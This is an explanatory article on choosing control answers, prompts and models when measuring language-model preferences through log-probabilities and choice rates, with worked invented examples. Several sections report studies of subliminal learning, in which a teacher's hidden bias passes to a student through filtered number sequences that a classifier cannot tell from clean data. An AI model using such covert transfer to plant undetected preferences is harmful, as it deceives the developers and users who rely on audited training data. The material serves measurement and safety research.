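# Choosing controls for measuring language model preferences

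## What a preference gap is and what a control does in it

A language model assigns probabilities to text. After the words "I'd like a cup of", it gives "tea" a high probability and "soup" a lower one. To test whether a model favours something, such as a brand, a nationality or its own writing, researchers usually compare the probability it assigns to that thing, the target, with the probability it assigns to something else, the control. The difference between the two probabilities is the preference gap. Much of the disagreement over published results comes from the choice of control, because the size of the gap, and sometimes its sign, depends on the control.

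### Log-probabilities and nats

A token is the smallest unit of text a language model handles, and may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for its Claude models. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of an answer of several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

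Products of small numbers are awkward to work with, so researchers take the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The result is a log-probability, measured in nats. Certainty is 0 nats, a probability of 20% is −1.6, and one in a thousand is −6.9. If a vocabulary splits a rare word into two tokens with log-probabilities of −6.0 and −0.5, the word's log-probability is their sum, −6.5.

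Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the log-probability gives the probability back. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a guide for developers, does this with an exponential function. The same operation turns a difference between two log-probabilities into the ratio of the two probabilities. A gap of 0.5 nats means the target is *e*^0.5, or about 1.65, times as probable as the control. At 0.7 nats the target is about twice as probable, and at 2.3 nats about ten times.

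A gap in nats measures only the ratio between two probabilities. The gap between 33% and 20% is 0.5 nats, and so is the gap between 0.033% and 0.020%, although a user would notice the first and probably never see the second.

Outsiders cannot always get a model's log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023, since archived) describes an interface that returns them only for the tokens the model produced and for at most five of the most likely tokens at each position, so a rare target may be missing. The usual fallback is to ask the question many times and measure the choice rate, which is the share of responses that give a particular answer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), for example, defines a preference for an animal as the proportion of responses that contain its name. Gaps between choice rates are measured in percentage points and are imprecise when the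 rates are low. If a word has a probability of one in a thousand, detecting a doubling of that probability takes thousands of samples.

### Prompts and models

The number also depends on the text before the answer, including the system prompt, which is an instruction that the model's operator places ahead of the user's message. In an example from Anthropic's *System prompts*, the operator instructs the model to respond only in Spanish, and the user then says hello in English. Any change to a system prompt can shift every probability that follows it.

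It depends on the model's training as well. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on additional data. The base model is the model as it stood before the fine-tuning under study, and the tuned model is what came out. (Some researchers keep "base model" for a model with pretraining only, as Tang, Anand and Paulo do in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). In other papers the "base model" is a chat model that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions, so it pays to check.)

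### The gap and what the control removes

With *a* for the answer, *c* for the prompt and *M* for the model, the general form is:

gap = log P_M(a | c) − log P_M′(a′ | c′)

The left-hand term is for the target, and the right-hand term, with the primes, is for the control. In a clean comparison, only one of *a*, *c* and *M* differs between the two terms.

Suppose that after "I'd like a cup of" a model gives "tea" a probability of 6% and "coffee" 2%. The preference gap is the difference between their log probabilities, which is log 3, or about 1.1 nats. After the vaguer "I'd like a", the probabilities might be 0.6% and 0.2%. "Tea" is now a tenth as likely because the model is less likely to mention a hot drink at all. "Coffee" has dropped by the same factor, so subtracting its log probability cancels the drop, and the gap is still 1.1 nats.

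*Why Steering Works* (2026), a paper on altering model behaviour, splits the probability of each answer in an opposed pair into two factors. The first is the probability that the model gives either answer, and the second is that answer's share of this probability. The first factor is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. The paper calls the logarithm of this ratio the "preference log-odds".

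The cancellation is valid because one can split any two probabilities in this way. But the remainder isn't necessarily a preference, because a control removes only what it has in common with the target. For example, "tea" may be more probable than "coffee" because "cup of tea" is a stock phrase in English. "Coffee" doesn't share that advantage, so using it as the control leaves the advantage in the gap.

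Because a preference gap is a subtraction, swapping target and control flips its sign. Gaps between answers to the same prompt, from the same model, also add up. If *a* is 2 nats above *b* and *b* is 1 nat above *c*, then *a* is 3 nats above *c*. These gaps therefore can't be cyclic, though human preferences can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choice rates can also be cyclic if the researcher asks about one pair of options at a time, because each pair is a new prompt.

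### Controls that nobody names

The same encyclopedia entry distinguishes preference from notions like "good" because a preference always ranks one item relative to another. Claims about models often leave out the other item. For example, someone might report that a model likes owls because it gives the word "owl" a probability of one in a thousand. Pythia, the family of small open models that Tang and colleagues mostly used, has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, so a model that spread its probability evenly would give each token about one in 50,000. The probability of "owl" is about fifty times that, but it may also be far below the probability of "dog". Anyone who calls the figure high has already chosen a control, perhaps without noticing.

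Writers on explanation have met the same problem in "why" questions, where they call the unstated alternative the foil. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty," which doesn't mention a foil. The explanation is acceptable if the foil is drinking nothing, but poor if the foil is drinking tea.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, brought foils to language models. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Methods that use no foil usually attribute this mostly to the preceding word, "from", which explains little beyond the "-ing" ending. Yin and Neubig instead subtracted the model's output for a foil from its output for "barking", and looked for the input words that changed the difference. The word that favoured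 "barking" was "dog" when the foil was "crying", and "stop" when the foil was "walking". They were explaining predictions rather than measuring preferences, but they used the same subtraction, and their result for a single output changed with the control.

### Where a control can sit

There are five places to put one.

- The answer: "tea" against "coffee" after "I'd like a cup of", in one model.
- The group in the sentence: "late" after "The plumber was", against "late" after "The electrician was" (an invented case).
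- The prompt: "owl" as a favourite animal when the system prompt is "You love owls", against "owl" when the system prompt is neutral.
- The model: "owl" from the tuned model against "owl" from the base model, with the same question.
- The author of a judged response: a model grades its own summary of an article and another model's summary of the same article.

The places are easy to confuse, partly because papers use similar names for different subtractions. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses "preference gap" only for the prompt version, the difference between a biased system prompt and neutral ones. *ChiEngMixBench* (2026), a test of how models mix Chinese and English technical terms, has a "Contextual Selection Gap". This is the difference in average log-probability per token between two complete sentences that are identical except for one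 block, which is an English term in one and its Chinese counterpart in the other. The paper warns that the result has meaning only within the pair and is not the absolute probability of mixing languages. Likewise, a gap between sentences about plumbers and sentences about electricians does not measure how the model treats either group on its own.

Controls for authorship matter whenever one model grades another's output. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) chose a Llama model to sort the answers of Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models, so that no model would grade answers from its own family.

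### Subliminal learning

Much of the recent evidence on controls comes from studies of subliminal learning. Researchers give a bias to one copy of a model, the teacher, often through a system prompt that begins "You love owls", and have it write thousands of number sequences. They filter out anything that refers to the bias, then fine-tune a second copy, the student, on the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answers "owl" more often than it did before the training.

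*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) credits the 2025 discovery to Alex Cloud and colleagues. The effect can be large, but it varies widely. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate of "owl" rose from 1.1% to an average of 30.7%, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points, while the rate for cats rose only from 1.7% to 6.5%. Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect in Qwen but found almost none in Ministral. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in one of four models.

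Researchers also disagree on whether teacher and student must be copies of the same model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) treats this as a requirement. Tang and colleagues found transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size and even architecture, though it was usually much weaker. They compared each student with control students trained in the same way on numbers from an unbiased model. Among the Pythia students that beat every control, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when the student matched its teacher and 0.8 points when the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data.

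The phenomenon is useful for studying controls because the bias is hard to detect in the training data. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's sequences from an unbiased model's, and it scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance. Hu and colleagues did recover the bias from the numbers, but they did so by comparing log-probabilities to find the system prompt that made the numbers most probable. Of their 20 reconstructed prompts, 18 named the right animal.

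A single control often isn't enough. *Subliminal Steering* counts a bias as transferred only if fine-tuning raises the target's probability relative to both the base model and a control model tuned on unbiased data. Tang and colleagues also checked the probability of the animal's name after arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts, where naming an animal would make no sense, to see whether training had made the word more likely everywhere.

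How large a preference gap looks depends on the unit. In the reproduction, a Qwen student trained on a Trump-loving teacher's numbers named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. The gap is 78 percentage points, a factor of 1,300, or a log ratio of 7.2 nats. If the control student had named Trump in half its answers, the log ratio could not have exceeded 0.7 nats.

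### A running example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A company fine-tunes a model, and somebody suspects that the tuned model prefers "emerald" as an answer to "My favourite colour is". To check, they score four answers to that prompt in the base model and in the tuned model. The table gives log-probabilities in nats, with probabilities in brackets.

| Answer | Base model | Tuned model |
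| --- | --- | --- |
| blue | −1.0 (36.8%) | −1.2 (30.1%) |
| green | −2.5 (8.2%) | −1.6 (20.2%) |
| emerald | −7.0 (0.09%) | −5.8 (0.30%) |
| crimson | −6.5 (0.15%) | −6.3 (0.18%) |

The four answers account for about 45% of the base model's probability and 51% of the tuned model's. The rest is spread over all other continuations of the sentence, including other colours, such as "red", and replies that don't name a colour. Emerald is the target. Any of the other three colours could serve as a control answer, and the base model could serve as a control model.

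## Stating the claim and what the control must hold fixed

"The tuned model prefers emerald" is too loose a claim to test because it leaves out what emerald is being compared with. In the invented table of four colours, the tuned model puts "emerald" 4.6 nats below "blue", which makes blue about 100 times as probable, and 0.5 nats above "crimson". Emerald is also 1.2 nats higher than in the base model, or about 3.3 times as probable as before. All three gaps are correct, but depending on which one they report, someone could conclude that the model disprefers emerald, slightly prefers it, or came to prefer it through training.

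The remedy is to write the claim as a difference between the test condition and a named control, and to list everything that must be the same in both. Four claims come up often.

| Claim | Target | Control | What must stay the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model prefers X to Y now | X after the prompt | Y after the prompt | Prompt and model |
| The model favours X more than before training | X from the tuned model | X from the model before that training | Prompt, answer and reply format |
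| The model favours X because of this instruction | X's gap over Y with the instruction | X's gap over Y without it | Model, question and both answers |
| The model favours its own work over equally good work by others | Its choice rate or score for its own response | The same for another author's response | Judge, task and quality of the responses |

The words "equally good" matter in the last claim because, if a model's summaries are better than its rival's, a judge that picks them is right.

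The claim about an instruction needs two subtractions. "Answer in one word" makes every colour name more probable, so "emerald" rises even though nobody told the model to like it. Comparing emerald's lead over another colour with and without the instruction removes the general rise. Hu and colleagues use this difference of differences in their work on subliminal learning. For a prompt *x*, an instruction *s*, a chosen response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻, the score is:

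w = [log P(y⁺ | x, s) − log P(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x)]

The score comes from logit-linear selection, a method for choosing training examples. Training on the selected examples passes on the instruction's influence, even to models unrelated to the one that computed the scores.

### A log-probability as a sum

To see what a control removes, it helps to write the log-probability of an answer as a sum of contributions:

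log P(a | c) ≈ wording + topic + format + preference

Wording is how common the word or phrase is in general. Topic is how well it fits the subject of the prompt. Format is how likely the model is to reply in this form, for example with just a colour name rather than a full sentence. Preference is the model's remaining tendency to give this answer over others that are equally common, fit the subject equally well and have the same form.

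Suppose the 4.6-nat gap between emerald and blue breaks down as follows. Emerald loses 4.0 nats because it is the rarer word and 1.0 because it is also a gemstone. The format is the same for both, so it contributes nothing. That leaves a preference of +0.4 for emerald, even though blue is 100 times as probable. Against crimson, which is about as rare as emerald, the wording might contribute only +0.1, which together with the same +0.4 preference gives the observed gap of 0.5. Researchers can observe only the total, so they need controls that make the unwanted contributions equal on both sides.

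| Control | What cancels | What can stay in besides the preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control answer | Format, if both answers have the same form; topic, if both fit equally well | Wording, if one answer is more common |
| Control group | Wording and format, because the scored word is the same | How well the word fits each group in fact |
| Baseline prompt | Wording, and any preference the model has without the instruction | Changes of topic or format between the two prompts |
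| Control model | Wording and topic, where training left them alone, and any preference that model already had | Changes of format or vocabulary due to training |
| Comparison response | The judge's general strictness, and the topic if both responses do the same task | Differences in quality, length and style |

Comparing against a baseline prompt or a control model also cancels some of the preference itself. If a model favoured emerald just as strongly before it was tuned, the gap between the tuned model and the base model is zero. That result is correct for a claim about the effect of training, but it hides the preference if the claim is about what the model favours now.

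### Matching the message to isolate the form

Linguists have had a similar problem for decades. They want to know whether a model has learned grammar, but the probability of a sentence depends on much more than its grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains when comparing probabilities can answer the question. In its account, a speaker or writer starts with a message and puts it into words, usually correctly but occasionally with an error. The probability of a string therefore depends on both the probability of its message and the probability of its form.

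For a grammatical sentence *g* and an ungrammatical sentence *u*, with most likely messages *m_g* and *m_u*, they derive:

log P(g) − log P(u) ≈ [log P(m_g) − log P(m_u)] + [log K − log ε]

Here ε is the small probability of making an error, and *K* is the number of different errors possible at that point. The first bracket depends on the message. The second depends on the form and is always positive, so if the messages are equally probable, the grammatical sentence should have the higher probability.

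Their main example compares "Cordelia went to the store herself" with the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself". Few people are called Cordelia, so a message about "him" is far more probable. If it is 1,000 times as probable (all the numbers here are invented), the message puts the Cordelia sentence 6.9 nats behind. If errors occur 2% of the time and three are possible, the grammatical form gives back log 150, or 5.0 nats. The ungrammatical sentence is still more probable by 1.9 nats, even though the error lowered its log probability by the full 5.0 nats. In "He went to the store himself" and "He went to the store herself", the messages are about equally probable, so the sentences differ by about 5.0 nats.

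GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in a single error and otherwise convey the same message. The derivation assumes that each message has exactly one correct wording. This is not literally true, since "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" describe the same event. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues address this by counting the choice of wording as part of the message. Their "message" therefore covers both the wording and the topic in the four-part sum, so matching it requires more than describing the same event.

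They derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, with two models for each language.

- Within minimal pairs, the log-probabilities of the two sentences should rise and fall together, because they share a message. They did, strongly. The correlation generally weakened as the sentences of a pair grew further apart in meaning, which a separate language model measured.
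- The gap within a pair should track the gap between human ratings of the two sentences. It did in both languages. The link should also weaken when the meanings match less well, and this held in English but not clearly in Chinese.
- Without pairing, probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly. The authors tried raw log-probability and four corrected scores. A grammatical sentence drawn at random outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, where 50% is chance. Within pairs, the grammatical sentence won about 80% of the time.

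The 280,000 pairs are evidence almost entirely about the correlation within pairs. Only about 2,100 had human ratings, and the least similar of those were dropped. The gain from 75% to 80% is also modest, although the 75% is for the best of the corrected scores and the two figures come from slightly different sets of sentences. Matching the message helps, but a fifth of the pairs still came out the wrong way round.

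The paper is part of a dispute over how to test whether language models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked models directly whether sentences were grammatical and found that their answers were unstable and close to chance. Other researchers re-ran the test with minimal pairs and concluded that the models agreed with people. In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that this holds models to a different standard, since people can judge a sentence on its own. The same three researchers call this the problem of double standards in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*. They argue that if probability reveals grammaticality, some threshold should divide the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical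 ones.

They have a point about the standard. A minimal pair only tests whether a model correctly ranks two sentences that a researcher has already matched, while a speaker can judge a single sentence on its own. Anyone can also blame a wrong ranking on a badly matched message. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues reduced that risk by measuring the match separately, and one of their predictions did fail. The argument about the threshold is weaker. If an unusual name can lower a sentence's probability more than a grammatical error does, then no threshold separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, even for a model with perfect grammar. The lack of a threshold is therefore little evidence about what the model has learned.

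Hu, Wilcox and colleagues also hold that asking models directly underestimates their knowledge of grammar, because a model could know the grammar without knowing the word "grammatical". Results from newer models count against this as a general rule. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) ranked the two sentences in each pair first by their probabilities, and then by the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether each sentence was grammatical. Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-4-31B ranked 58.9% of pairs correctly by sentence probability and 88.3% by the probability of "Yes". Both methods still compare the two sentences of a pair, so the result supports changing the measurement but not dropping the control.

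Studies of preference usually reverse these roles. The researcher cares about the message, such as which colour the model names, and has to match the form. Comparing "Emerald" with "I'd have to say blue" is as badly controlled as comparing "Cordelia" with "he".

### Where the sum breaks down

The sum treats each contribution as having the same size whatever the others are. This is approximately true for some influences. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) pushed a chat model towards various personas by putting example answers in the prompt while also altering the model's internal activations. They modelled the log-odds of a persona-matching answer as a starting value plus a contribution from each method. For settings left out of the fitting, the predicted probabilities correlated at 0.98 with the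 chat model's actual ones. This is good evidence that two influences can add up on a logarithmic scale, but not that wording, topic, format and preference always do.

An answer can lose probability merely because another answer gained some, since the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. In the running example, "blue" lost some probability while "green" more than doubled, so the drop in "blue" may not reflect a preference against blue. This effect lowers the log probability of every other answer to the prompt by the same number of nats. Comparing "blue" with a control answer therefore cancels the effect, provided that the control isn't the answer that gained, but comparing across prompts or models does not.

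The other complication is interaction, in which one contribution changes the size of another. White and Arase looked for an interaction between word frequency and grammar. They rebuilt BLiMP, a set of 67 types of English minimal pair made from templates, with common, rare and very rare words. Rare words made sentences much less probable, but this effect mostly cancelled within pairs. The seven base models' accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower with very rare words than with common ones.

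The effect of rarity didn't cancel for some types of pair. On one type of passive, average accuracy fell by 14 points, from about 80%. One such pair is "Splicers weren't readjusted" and "Splicers weren't flounced". To rank it, a model must have learned that "flounce" takes no object, but the word was probably too rare in its training data. Both sentences contain a rare verb, so the penalty for rarity is about the same for each, but rarity also shrinks the effect of grammar, which the pair was supposed to isolate. On eight types of pair where the models' accuracy had fallen, native speakers' accuracy also fell, from 97.7% to 87.7%, and they declined to choose in about a third of the very rare cases. Some of the loss therefore comes from poor test sentences. When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two of three annotators agreed with the intended answer, the models' decline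 shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points.

### Preference when every answer is valid

A model may favour an answer because it is better or more accurate, which complicates most claims about preference. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, avoided this by asking models for a number between 1 and 30, where all thirty answers are valid. They define preference as the model's "context-dependent allocation of probability among these answers". This is broader than the preference term in the sum, because it includes whatever the model has learned about how common each number is and how it is split into tokens. For example, a model that says 17 because people often write 17 would count as preferring 17.

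For each number, they computed the probability that the model writes its digits and then something other than a digit, so that the "1" in "17" doesn't count as the answer 1. They then divided by the total for all thirty numbers. This removes the effect of how likely the model is to reply with a number in digits at all, which is the part of the format contribution that all the answers share. Qwen3-4B, a small open chat model, gave 17 a share of 0.79, and a related version gave it 0.82. The larger Qwen3-8B split almost all of the probability between 15 (0.53) and 17 (0.47).

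The rest of the format's contribution didn't cancel out. In a separate comparison on six questions, Huang and Liu added an empty block where Qwen3-4B would normally write its reasoning. The average share of 17 rose from 0.284 to 0.854, although the request was the same and the model did no reasoning.

Most of the study concerns what happens inside the models. Huang and Liu searched for a single neuron (one of the network's many small units) whose activity affects the choice. When they silenced it and asked Qwen3-4B for a number from 1 to 40, using wordings not used in the search, the model answered 17 in 77% of replies, up from 2%. They also made 72 small, fixed changes to this neuron and another one, and predicted in advance whether 17 would gain or lose against 23. The predictions were correct for 70 of the changes.

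In one case the same change favoured 17 and also made it lose. The table gives each number's share before and after.

| Number | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 0.596 | 0.492 |
| 15 | 0.404 | 0.507 |
| 23 | 0.00000018 | 0.00000010 |

The change raised 17 by 0.4 nats relative to 23 but lowered it relative to 15, and the model's answer switched to 15. The claim that the change makes the model favour 17 is therefore true with 23 as the control answer and false with 15.

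Huang and Liu chose this prompt because the answer switched, and 15 and 17 were unusually close there before the change. On another wording, a slightly larger change to the same neuron moved the model 0.36 nats in the same direction, but 17 led by 10.9 nats. The answer therefore remained 17, and counting answers would not have detected the shift. The experiments also don't explain why the models prefer 17, since the neuron can shift the preference without being its usual cause. When Huang and Liu gave the neuron the activity it has under a differently worded instruction, the answers on average barely moved towards those that the other instruction produces.

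The claim that training caused a preference needs its own control. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The base models got a pattern of questions and answers to continue, which forces a number at that point, so Ansari started the tuned models' replies with "Answer: " to keep the format roughly the same. All 15 tuned models spread their probability less evenly over the numbers from 1 to 30 than their base models did. However, the probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. In Gemma-3-4B it went from 0.92 times an even share to 30 times, and in Qwen3-1.7B from 5.3 times to 0.01. The comparison therefore supports the claim that tuning makes models favour some numbers more strongly, but not the claim that it generally makes them favour 17.

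Ansari uses an even spread across the options as the standard, arguing that a model with no reason to prefer any option should treat them all alike. Huang and Liu reject that requirement because equally valid answers need not be equally probable. An even spread is a reasonable control for someone who wants to use a model as a random number generator. The base model is a better control for a claim about what training did, because base models don't spread their answers perfectly evenly either.

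Claims about kinds of number need still more care. Between 1 and 5, tuned models at first seemed to favour odd numbers by a factor of 7.3, but only because 3 was the top answer in 30 of the 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format. Ansari then removed each model's top answer, the two ends of the range and the multiples of five, which left too few numbers to compare in the short ranges. Between 1 and 100, the tuned models still favoured odd numbers by a factor of about 2.1, against 1.2 for the base models. An apparent preference for primes remains unexplained. Up to 30, the only non-primes left to compare them with were 9, 21 and 27, which are all multiples of three, so a preference for primes would look almost the same as an aversion to multiples of three. Ansari estimates that separating the two would take a range of 1 to 1,000.

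## Choosing the control answer

Any other answer to the same prompt can serve as a control answer, so the hard part is usually choosing among many candidates. In the running example, whether emerald's gap is positive or negative depends on which colour is used as the control. All figures are in nats.

| Control answer | Gap in the base model | Gap in the tuned model | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
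| blue | −6.0 | −4.6 | +1.4 |
| green | −4.5 | −4.2 | +0.3 |
| crimson | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

Emerald's gap of −4.6 against blue means that users would see far more blue than emerald. It is not evidence of an aversion to emerald, because blue is a much more common word and answer, and crimson's gap against blue is even larger, at −5.1.

The gap of −4.2 against green partly reflects wording. Emerald is a kind of green, so a model that leaned towards emerald might well answer "green". We can tell from the gap that the model rarely uses the more specific word, but we learn little about how it ranks emerald among colours in general.

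Crimson is the closest match to emerald because it is also a rare name for a shade. The gap of +0.5 supports the claim that the tuned model favours emerald over one comparable colour, but it doesn't show that the model favours emerald over rare shades in general, since the model may treat crimson unusually. Users wouldn't notice much difference, because both answers have probabilities of 0.3% or less.

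### Number of tokens

Each extra token can only lower an answer's summed log-probability, so long answers tend to score worse than short ones. Researchers often correct for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) compares both scores, and *LUMOS* (2026) uses a per-token average to measure how strongly a model favours an answer.

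For answers of a word or two, averaging the token log-probabilities is usually worse than summing them. Once the model has written a word's first token, the later ones are often nearly certain, which raises the average. Suppose a vocabulary splits "vermilion" into three tokens with log-probabilities of −9.0, −0.4 and −0.1, while "red" is one token at −4.0 (invented numbers). The sums are −9.5 and −4.0, which makes red about 245 times as probable. The averages are −3.2 and −4.0, which ranks vermilion higher. Dividing the sums by the number of letters gives −1.1 and −1.3, so vermilion still ranks higher.

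Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, found this problem with real verbs. They tested small Pythia models on subject-verb agreement, as in "the athlete knows". For some verbs, the plural form, such as "admire", is one token and the singular, "admires", is two. With per-token averages, the singular form scored higher in every case after early training, even when the subject was plural.

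Sums aren't neutral either. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on text stripped of every sentence containing a particular grammatical construction. One test compared sentences like "I'm not playing anymore" with "I'm playing anymore", where the grammatical sentence is the longer one. The table shows how often, over 100 pairs, models trained without the construction scored the grammatical sentence higher.

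| Training text | Summed score | Per-token score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 68 million tokens | 18% | 75% |
| 5.6 billion tokens | 54% | 91% |

Guessing would give 50%. On the same sentences, the smaller model is far below 50% with one score and far above it with the other. Anyone who looked only at the last column would conclude that these models had learned a rule that their training text never directly showed them.

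Averages also favour long answers simply because they are long. In the outputs analysed in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025), tokens became more predictable as a response went on, with the average log-probability rising by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after the twentieth.

Some corrections fall between using the raw sum and dividing it by the number of tokens. One of the scores in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* divides the sum by ((5 + *n*)/6)^α, where *n* is the number of tokens and the researcher sets α. With α at 1, a two-token answer has its sum divided by 1.17 instead of 2. Another option is to divide by the number of characters, which doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that dividing by characters often ranked candidate answers better than per-token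 averages did on two tests of common-sense reasoning, but not in every setting. None of these formulas is right in general, and each gives the researcher another choice that can change the result.

A control with the same number of tokens as the target is safer. If both have *n* tokens, the gap between their average log-probabilities is the gap between the sums divided by *n*, so both gaps have the same sign. Token counts need checking for each model because vocabularies differ. When no match exists, the sum is the better default for short answers, since it is the log-probability the model assigns to the whole answer.

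For sentences, a researcher can swap a word for another of the same length instead of deleting it. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a set of minimal pairs in several languages, includes both kinds of pair for seven of those languages. It concludes that the one-token difference created by deletion didn't distort the results for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. It also notes that a swapped-in word can clash with the rest of the sentence and make the test too easy. Deleting one word from a full sentence may therefore do little harm, though the results from Sindlinger and colleagues are a reason to check.

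Matching also helps because a word's probability can depend on whether the vocabulary has a single token for it. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found that this bias was smaller in larger models but did not seem to fade over training.

### Capitals, spaces and plurals

A model can write the same answer as "blue" or "Blue", with or without a leading space, and each version has its own probability. If the prompt leads the model to begin its reply with a capital letter, a lower-case target is at a disadvantage against a capitalised control, regardless of which colour the model prefers.

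Matching the capitalisation makes the comparison fair, but the model may still rarely write any of the answers being compared. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, scored thirty colour names in lower case. Before any training, "blue" had 88.5% of the thirty names' combined probability, but only about 0.02% of the model's total probability. Presumably most replies began with a capital or were full sentences.

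The alternative is to add up the probabilities of all the versions. *RBCorr* (2026), a method for correcting biased responses, does this for "Yes" with and without a leading space. Adding can change which answer wins. In an example from *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), an answer with two versions at 0.25 each beats an answer with a single version at 0.40, although a model that always writes its most probable token would write the second answer. The total therefore better measures which answer the model favours, though the probability of a single version better predicts what it will print. A word can also be the start of a longer word, just as a digit can be the start of a longer number, so the probability of "blue" may include some of "blueberry" unless the researcher also checks what comes next.

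Singular and plural forms differ in frequency as well as grammar. In the Pythia models' training text, "is" occurs about 2.5 times as often as "are", and "admire" about nine times as often as "admires". Michaelov and Arnett found that early in training the models almost always gave "is" a higher probability than "are", whatever the subject, and generally preferred the plural form of the other verbs. This preference was much weaker for "stimulate", which is only 2.2 times as common as "stimulates". That is the smallest ratio among the verbs other than "be".

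An "owls" target needs a plural control, such as "dogs", and a prompt that allows a plural. Both answers also need to fit the prompt's last word. For example, "My favourite gem is an" can be followed by "emerald" but not "ruby".

### Word frequency

A model usually gives a rare word a lower probability than a common one, whichever it favours. Subtracting the difference in log frequency from the gap corrects for this only if probability rises in proportion to frequency in that context. "The", for example, is the most common word in English but a very unlikely answer to a question about favourite colours.

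An older score for whole sentences, the syntactic log-odds ratio, makes a similar adjustment. It takes the sentence's log-probability, subtracts the log-probability its words would have if drawn independently at their usual frequencies, and divides by the sentence's length. According to *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019), earlier researchers had found it the best predictor of how acceptable people find a sentence, but it did not perform well with the models in the 2019 study. Another method divides the answer's probability by the probability of the same wording after a second prompt, which needs to be chosen with equal care.

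Matching avoids the need for a formula, and *FreqBLiMP* gives a good indication of how well it works. White and Arase drew the nouns, verbs and adjectives from three frequency bands and generated 1,000 pairs of each of the 67 types for each band. They measured frequency on the Zipf scale, where one point is a factor of ten and a score of 3 means about one occurrence per million words. The bands were 3.5 to 5.5, 2.4 to 3.2 and 1.2 to 2.2. They used the frequency of the exact form in the sentence, such as "walks", not of the dictionary entry "walk".

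Moving from the most common to the rarest words lowered the log-probability of the grammatical sentences by an average of 2.58 nats per word, or about 20 nats for an eight-word sentence. Matching removed nearly all of this effect from the gap between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which averaged 2.70 nats in the common band and 2.62 in the very rare band. Accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.0%.

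The same numbers show the danger of matching badly. A sentence contained only about 3.4 words from the controlled bands, so each replacement lowered the log probability by very roughly 6 nats. That is over twice the grammatical gap the test was meant to detect, and more than emerald's whole deficit against blue.

Changing word frequency also changes other properties of a sentence. Sentences in the common and very rare bands had almost the same number of words, but the average token count rose from 9.7 to 14.0 because tokenizers split rare words into more pieces. When White and Arase compared only pairs with similar token counts, the loss of accuracy grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points. This rules out length as the explanation for the loss, although the comparison kept only a third of the pairs.

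Common words can mislead a model by forming plausible sequences with the words next to them. One sentence contained the words "this lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants", and the model had to choose between "has" and "have". The subject is the lieutenant, but "sergeants have" is a plausible sequence. Such misleading plurals lowered the models' accuracy by 24.3 points with common words and 17.1 points with very rare ones. A control answer may therefore match the target's overall frequency and still form a stock phrase with the end of the prompt, as "tea" does after "cup of".

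### The same words in a different order

When the answers are whole sentences, both can sometimes use the same words. *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (Tur, Kamath and Reddy, 2025) studied phrases that can change places after a verb. English speakers usually say "I met the man at the park", but they may put the place first when the description of the man is long, as in "I met at the park the tall man selling water to marathon runners".

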